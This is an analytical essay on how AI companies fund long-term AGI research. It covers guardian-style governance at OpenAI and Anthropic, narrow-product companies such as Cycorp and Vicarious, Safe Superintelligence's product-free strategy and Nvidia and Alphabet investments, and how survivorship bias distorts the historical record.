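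Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, add that a controller who loses such a fight may damage the mission. They found only one earlier company in which self-appointed guardians could override investors, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the months that followed. In 2022 it overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed while the directors and many researchers most concerned about safety left.

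Two failures are too few to prove a rule, and in both cases the guardians took an extreme step with little preparation. Delaying one release, or seeing information early, would give employees less reason to revolt than suddenly removing a popular chief executive. Fried also argues that guardians who know investors can remove them will avoid extreme steps, and so may last long enough to influence smaller decisions. He accepts that Anthropic has not tested this theory under pressure. He says that having to consult guardians can also "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving company, and neither Sutskever nor Murati copied the arrangement at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

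Employees can defend a company's mission as well as defeat it. OpenAI's staff sided with Altman, but researchers who had joined a company for its mission might threaten to leave if managers abandoned it. Anthropic's Class E shares turn a little of this informal power into votes. What the staff would protect is less clear now that they can sell their shares. Many would probably defend popular research, but perhaps no one would defend a small team working on an unfashionable idea.

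Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they are harder to resist as suppliers because Anthropic needs their chips. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the leases equal about six years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic may be able to afford them easily, since its revenue has been growing fast and the payments will fall due over many years. But trustees who wanted the company to slow its sales and spend longer on research would still have to find the money for the leases.

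A permanent voting majority protects founders from investors who demand a product next quarter, but customers can still leave for a competitor's better model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to improve its own AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. It also told investors that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own. Shareholders did not force either position on it.

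A legal commitment to long-horizon research would have to be much narrower than anything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's stated purpose. It might reserve a fixed percentage of each year's computing hours for projects with no planned release, let an outside auditor count those hours, and require the trust's consent to lower the percentage. Managers would argue about which projects qualified. But the auditor's figures would reveal a breach, and the trustees could enforce the rule without judging the science or dismissing anyone.

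## Companies that live on narrow products, and companies that postpone products

Google and Meta can pay for AGI research out of advertising revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic out of sales of their models. A small company that wants to build general AI has no such income at first. Some have done narrow work for clients and spent the profits on research. Others, several of them founded since 2024 by well-known researchers from the large laboratories, have persuaded investors to fund years of research before they have anything to sell.

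### General AI paid for by narrow work

Cycorp is the longest-running example. Douglas Lenat began its project, Cyc, at a research consortium in Texas in 1984 and turned it into a company about ten years later. He thought a machine would need common sense before it could learn much by itself, so his staff wrote down everyday knowledge as logical statements, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. The collection eventually grew to tens of millions of statements.

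Cycorp supported itself largely by applying Cyc to the problems of government agencies and businesses. For the Cleveland Clinic, it built a system that let medical researchers query patient databases in ordinary English. The product used much of the general system, including its reasoning software. But Cycorp also had to add knowledge about heart surgery and how the hospital stored its records, which did little to improve Cyc's knowledge of everyday life.

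The income helped Lenat continue until his death in 2023, far longer than most investors would have waited. By then language models had learned a great deal of everyday knowledge just by training on text. Lenat could learn from clients such as hospitals whether his work satisfied them, but not whether there was a quicker way to reach his larger goal.

In 2015 Numenta handed its product, Grok, to another company so that it could return to research. Jeff Hawkins had co-founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the brain's cortex learns and to build machines on the same principles. Grok monitored computer servers and warned when their measurements looked unusual. It ran on Numenta's own learning method, but it only needed to predict a stream of numbers, which was a small part of what Hawkins was trying to explain.

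Dileep George, who had co-founded Numenta with Hawkins, left to start Vicarious in 2010 with the entrepreneur Scott Phoenix. They wanted to build human-level AI, and their investors included Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Vicarious's best-known research was a vision system that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. The company later began supplying robots that handled and packed goods. In 2022 Alphabet's robot software company, Intrinsic, bought Vicarious for a reported $100 million. The sale separated the research from the product, because George and other researchers joined DeepMind, another Alphabet company, rather than Intrinsic.

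Custom work tends to add little to a general system because clients pay to have a specific problem solved by a deadline. The cheapest solution is often a special-purpose program, and much of the labour goes into cleaning the client's data and connecting the program to the client's other software, both of which differ from one client to the next. A company that does one kind of job well will also attract more of the same work.

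Suppose 15 of a company's 20 people serve clients and five do research. If a tenth of the client work is also useful for the general system, the company has the equivalent of 6.5 researchers. If investors instead paid for all 20 to do research but the money ran out after three years, the company would have done 60 person-years of research. The company with clients would do the equivalent of 65 in ten years. Slow progress can therefore add up to as much, provided the research is still worth finishing by then. Even if a company has the time, the field may change while it works, as it did for Lenat.

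A company that sells access to a general model is in a much better position, because far more than a tenth of its customer work may also improve the general system. Cycorp came closest to this among the older companies, because its applications shared one body of knowledge, but its staff still had to add by hand much of what each client needed.

### Companies that postpone products

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, the month after he left OpenAI. On its website, SSI promises to build one product, a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". When the company started, Fortune (2024) asked how it would cover its costs.

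In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI was concentrating on research for the moment and that the way to make money would "reveal itself". The funding history in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) shows that investors have not insisted on a more definite answer.

| Date | Money raised by SSI | Reported value of the company |
|---|---|---|
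| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

SSI has roughly 50 employees and has raised about $160 million per employee. By late November 2026, 29 months after its founding, it had released no model, product, research paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026).

Several other researchers have left employers committed to a different approach and founded their own companies. Yann LeCun's is working on world models, and Jerry Tworek's Core Automation is looking for new ways for machines to learn. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly from their own trial and error instead of from human text. A company with a successful language model would be reluctant to put any of these ideas first.

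### Can a company without products afford enough research?

OpenAI spends more on experiments in a year than SSI had raised by the end of 2025. When Patel pointed this out, Sutskever replied that the gap in resources available for research is much smaller. A company with customers needs a lot of its compute to serve them. It also employs engineers and salespeople, and some of its researchers work on product features. What remains for research is split among many projects and several kinds of model.

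The figures for OpenAI give this argument some support. Its research and development compute was projected to cost $9 billion in 2025, and Mark Chen's list had about 300 projects, an average of $30 million each. If SSI planned to spend $2 billion of its first $3 billion on compute over four years, it would have $500 million a year, or $50 million for each of ten projects.

However, the average is misleading because OpenAI gives large blocks of compute to a few main projects, and one of those could easily receive more than SSI's whole budget. Sutskever's argument is strongest for projects that struggle for resources inside a large company, such as the one Tworek wanted to pursue. A small laboratory trying to train a better version of the usual language model would be at a severe disadvantage.

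Sutskever also argued that a new idea doesn't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously, used two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that researchers came to trust it by testing it with more and more compute. A laboratory with 50 promising ideas might be unable to tell which was the next transformer.

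Sutskever agreed about the history but thought SSI had enough compute to show that its approach was right. Eight months later he accepted Nvidia's investment, saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The two statements are compatible because finding a method can be cheap even if building the best possible system with it is very expensive. So a research company needs more money when its research succeeds. SSI could probably have continued small experiments for years on what it already had, but it went back to investors because, by its own account, the experiments had gone well.

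### What the company gives up

A company with no release schedule can let its researchers fail for longer. In the earlier example of a method that usually fails, the team had an 80 percent chance of having nothing to show at its first quarterly review. If investors wait two years before asking for results, the chance of having nothing to show by then is 17 percent.

But investors still have to decide whether to keep funding the company. Suppose a five-year project needs two more rounds of funding, and each has a 70 percent chance of succeeding if the company has no results yet. The project then has a 49 percent chance of lasting all five years, slightly lower than the 53 percent in the earlier example of a company under strong competition. Raising all the money at the start would remove this risk, which is a good reason for a research company to raise more than it can immediately use.

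Investors may already be less patient with SSI than its founding statement suggests. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some investors, thought to include Nvidia and Alphabet, were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. The report deserves some caution because it also repeated a prediction by SSI investor Gavin Baker that the company would launch its first model within days, and no model appeared.

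FutureSearch accordingly lowered its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, from 38 percent in August to 3 percent by late November. It thinks SSI's first release will most likely be a research publication or demonstration, but it gives a 40 percent chance that SSI will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

SSI's reported value rose more than sixfold in seven months while it had no product, and so no sales figures that could disappoint investors. If a first product sold badly, investors might value the company less than they did when it sold nothing. SSI therefore has a financial reason to postpone its first release even after that release would be scientifically useful.

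Researchers would also learn things from a product that they cannot learn in a laboratory. Patel argued that aircraft and widely used software became safer largely because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason why AI should be different. Sutskever accepted much of this. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because even people who work on AI find it hard to imagine a much more powerful system until they see one. He added that this change of mind might affect SSI's plans.

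The kind of AI Sutskever has in mind may especially need users. He compared it to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. It would learn much of what it knows on the job, through trial and error. SSI can test the learning method without customers, but it cannot know in advance everything the system would learn from them. Sutskever said that even a "straight shot" at superintelligence, without weaker products along the way, would include a gradual release.

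He told Patel that SSI might abandon the straight shot because powerful AI does more good when people can use it, and because superintelligence might take too long. His main argument for keeping to the plan was that companies in the market have to make difficult compromises to compete, and SSI does not. All three points are reasonable, and they explain why a company might start without products and later decide to sell some.

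Without products, SSI avoided the competition for chips that Sutskever's former colleagues at OpenAI faced from ChatGPT, but it still had to compete for staff. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy the company. SSI refused, but co-founder Gross left for Meta's superintelligence laboratory a year after SSI started, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

### When the investor also sells the chips

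SSI still depends on large technology companies for hardware. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Nvidia had bought stakes in the company, around the time Google Cloud agreed to supply it with TPUs. Under the July 2026 agreement, SSI will use Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems to increase its compute tenfold, and *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI expected to do this within 12 months.

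An investor that supplies chips can be more patient than an ordinary one because some of its money comes back. Suppose Nvidia invests $5 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on Nvidia systems that cost $2 billion to make. Nvidia has then spent $2 billion on a stake that would have cost other investors $5 billion. This works only if Nvidia has chips to spare. If another customer would have paid $5 billion for the same systems, the stake has cost Nvidia the full $5 billion.

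Nvidia said in its announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) that it had invested in SSI after obtaining rare access to its research, and that the two companies would work together on Nvidia's current and future computing systems. Besides gaining a customer, Nvidia will learn early what kind of chips a new method will need if SSI finds a new way for machines to learn. Nvidia has made a similar arrangement with Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. It is to supply the company with at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems and has made what it calls a significant investment.

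Nvidia's managers saw SSI's research and chose to fund more of it. Their decision is useful evidence for outsiders, who have almost no other information about the work. But Nvidia had several possible reasons to invest, including future chip sales, so the decision does not show how good its managers thought the research was.

SSI is at risk because Nvidia is both its chip supplier and one of its largest investors. A laboratory can normally look for cheaper chips if its supplier raises prices, or for new investors if the old ones lose interest. If Nvidia lost confidence in SSI, SSI could face both problems at once. SSI's earlier agreement with Google gives it some protection, although Google also develops models that would compete with whatever SSI eventually releases.

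### Alphabet's stake in Discovery Loop

Alphabet also has a stake in Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that Jeff Dean and three colleagues left Google to start in August 2026. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that they aim to build AI that can solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. In December the company announced that it had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round, led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. More than 200 individuals also invested, including LeCun and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

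*Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Discovery Loop is building AI that runs experiments. In each "improvement loop", software agents try to improve part of the company's models or infrastructure, and its systems learn from the results. Dean reported that the company had run more than 5,000 of these loops. Its 43 staff had also built their own systems for storing files, tracking code changes and scheduling work on chips.

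Dean said that by various metrics, which he did not name, his staff were at least ten times as productive per person as anything they had seen elsewhere. A new company has no customers to support and no old software to maintain, so its staff might get much more research done each day even without better AI. The number of loops is also hard to interpret because he did not say how many produced an improvement.

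Discovery Loop is moving toward customers much sooner than SSI. Less than four months after its launch, it had begun sharing early results with a small group of companies. Its plan makes this easier because a system that improves software or runs experiments can be useful long before it is generally intelligent. Dean expects the work to take a long time, but he may have something to sell along the way, and he can use the system to speed up his own research. Discovery Loop therefore needs patient investors less than a company that intends to wait for superintelligence does.

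Alphabet has not disclosed the size of its stake, but the direct financial return is unlikely to matter much to the company. If Alphabet owned 5 percent and Discovery Loop became worth $50 billion, the stake would be worth $2.5 billion, just over 1 percent of what Alphabet planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

The relationship is probably worth more. Once Dean and his colleagues had decided to leave, Alphabet could only choose whether to stay connected to them by investing. An investor usually hears about a company's progress before the public does, and is well placed to propose a partnership, sell computing capacity or make an offer for the whole company. Bringing people back can be expensive. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from Noam Shazeer's start-up and rehire him with some of his colleagues. If Google had owned part of that company, some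 of the money would have returned to it.

Alphabet also shares the cost of failure with other investors, who carry most of the loss. If the team had stayed at Google and spent $1.2 billion on a project with a 90 percent chance of failing, Google would most likely have lost the whole amount, and the chips the team used would have been unavailable for Gemini. The research is also easier to leave alone outside Google, because no Google manager has to defend it whenever a Gemini release is late.

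But Alphabet would receive only a small part of any gains. A minority shareholder can't normally direct a company's research or stop it from selling to competitors. If Discovery Loop invents a better way to train models, Anthropic may be able to buy it on the same terms as Google, whereas Google can put its own researchers' inventions straight into Gemini and Search. Isomorphic Labs is between these two arrangements, as a separate company that Alphabet still controls.

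The investment may also encourage other researchers to leave. They can now see that Alphabet might help fund them, which makes starting a company less risky and less damaging to their relationship with Google. Losing a small team with an unusual idea does Google little harm, but Dean and Vinyals had helped lead Gemini, so Google lost people who were important to both its current models and its long-term research.

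Alphabet now has stakes in Discovery Loop, SSI and Anthropic while also funding its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. The stakes restore some of the research variety it lost by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, since the three companies choose their own research. For a company as rich as Alphabet, they are a cheap hedge against being wrong about Gemini. They are less helpful to the researchers still at Google DeepMind, because Alphabet may prefer investing in an unusual idea at another company to giving it chips internally.

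### The companies that left few records

Surviving companies make both ways of paying for research look better than they are. Cycorp is easy to study because it lasted for decades, and Vicarious because famous investors backed it and Alphabet bought it. Ben Goertzel's Webmind, which tried to build general AI in the late 1990s while developing financial prediction software, ran out of money in 2001. People still know about it largely because Goertzel kept writing about AGI afterwards.

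Missing records can make the survival rate look much higher than it was. Suppose 20 companies try to fund general AI with narrow products and two survive. If both survivors leave good records but only two of the 18 failures do, a historian will find four companies and calculate a survival rate of one half, when the true rate was one in ten. Most of the existing records also come from founders, who tend to remember a shortage of money more readily than a flaw in their idea.

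Secrecy could make the new research companies even harder to judge. DeepMind published many of its results while it was losing money, so scientists could learn from its work whatever happened to the company. If SSI closed, outsiders would know how much it had raised and from whom, but not whether its method had failed or its investors had given up too soon.
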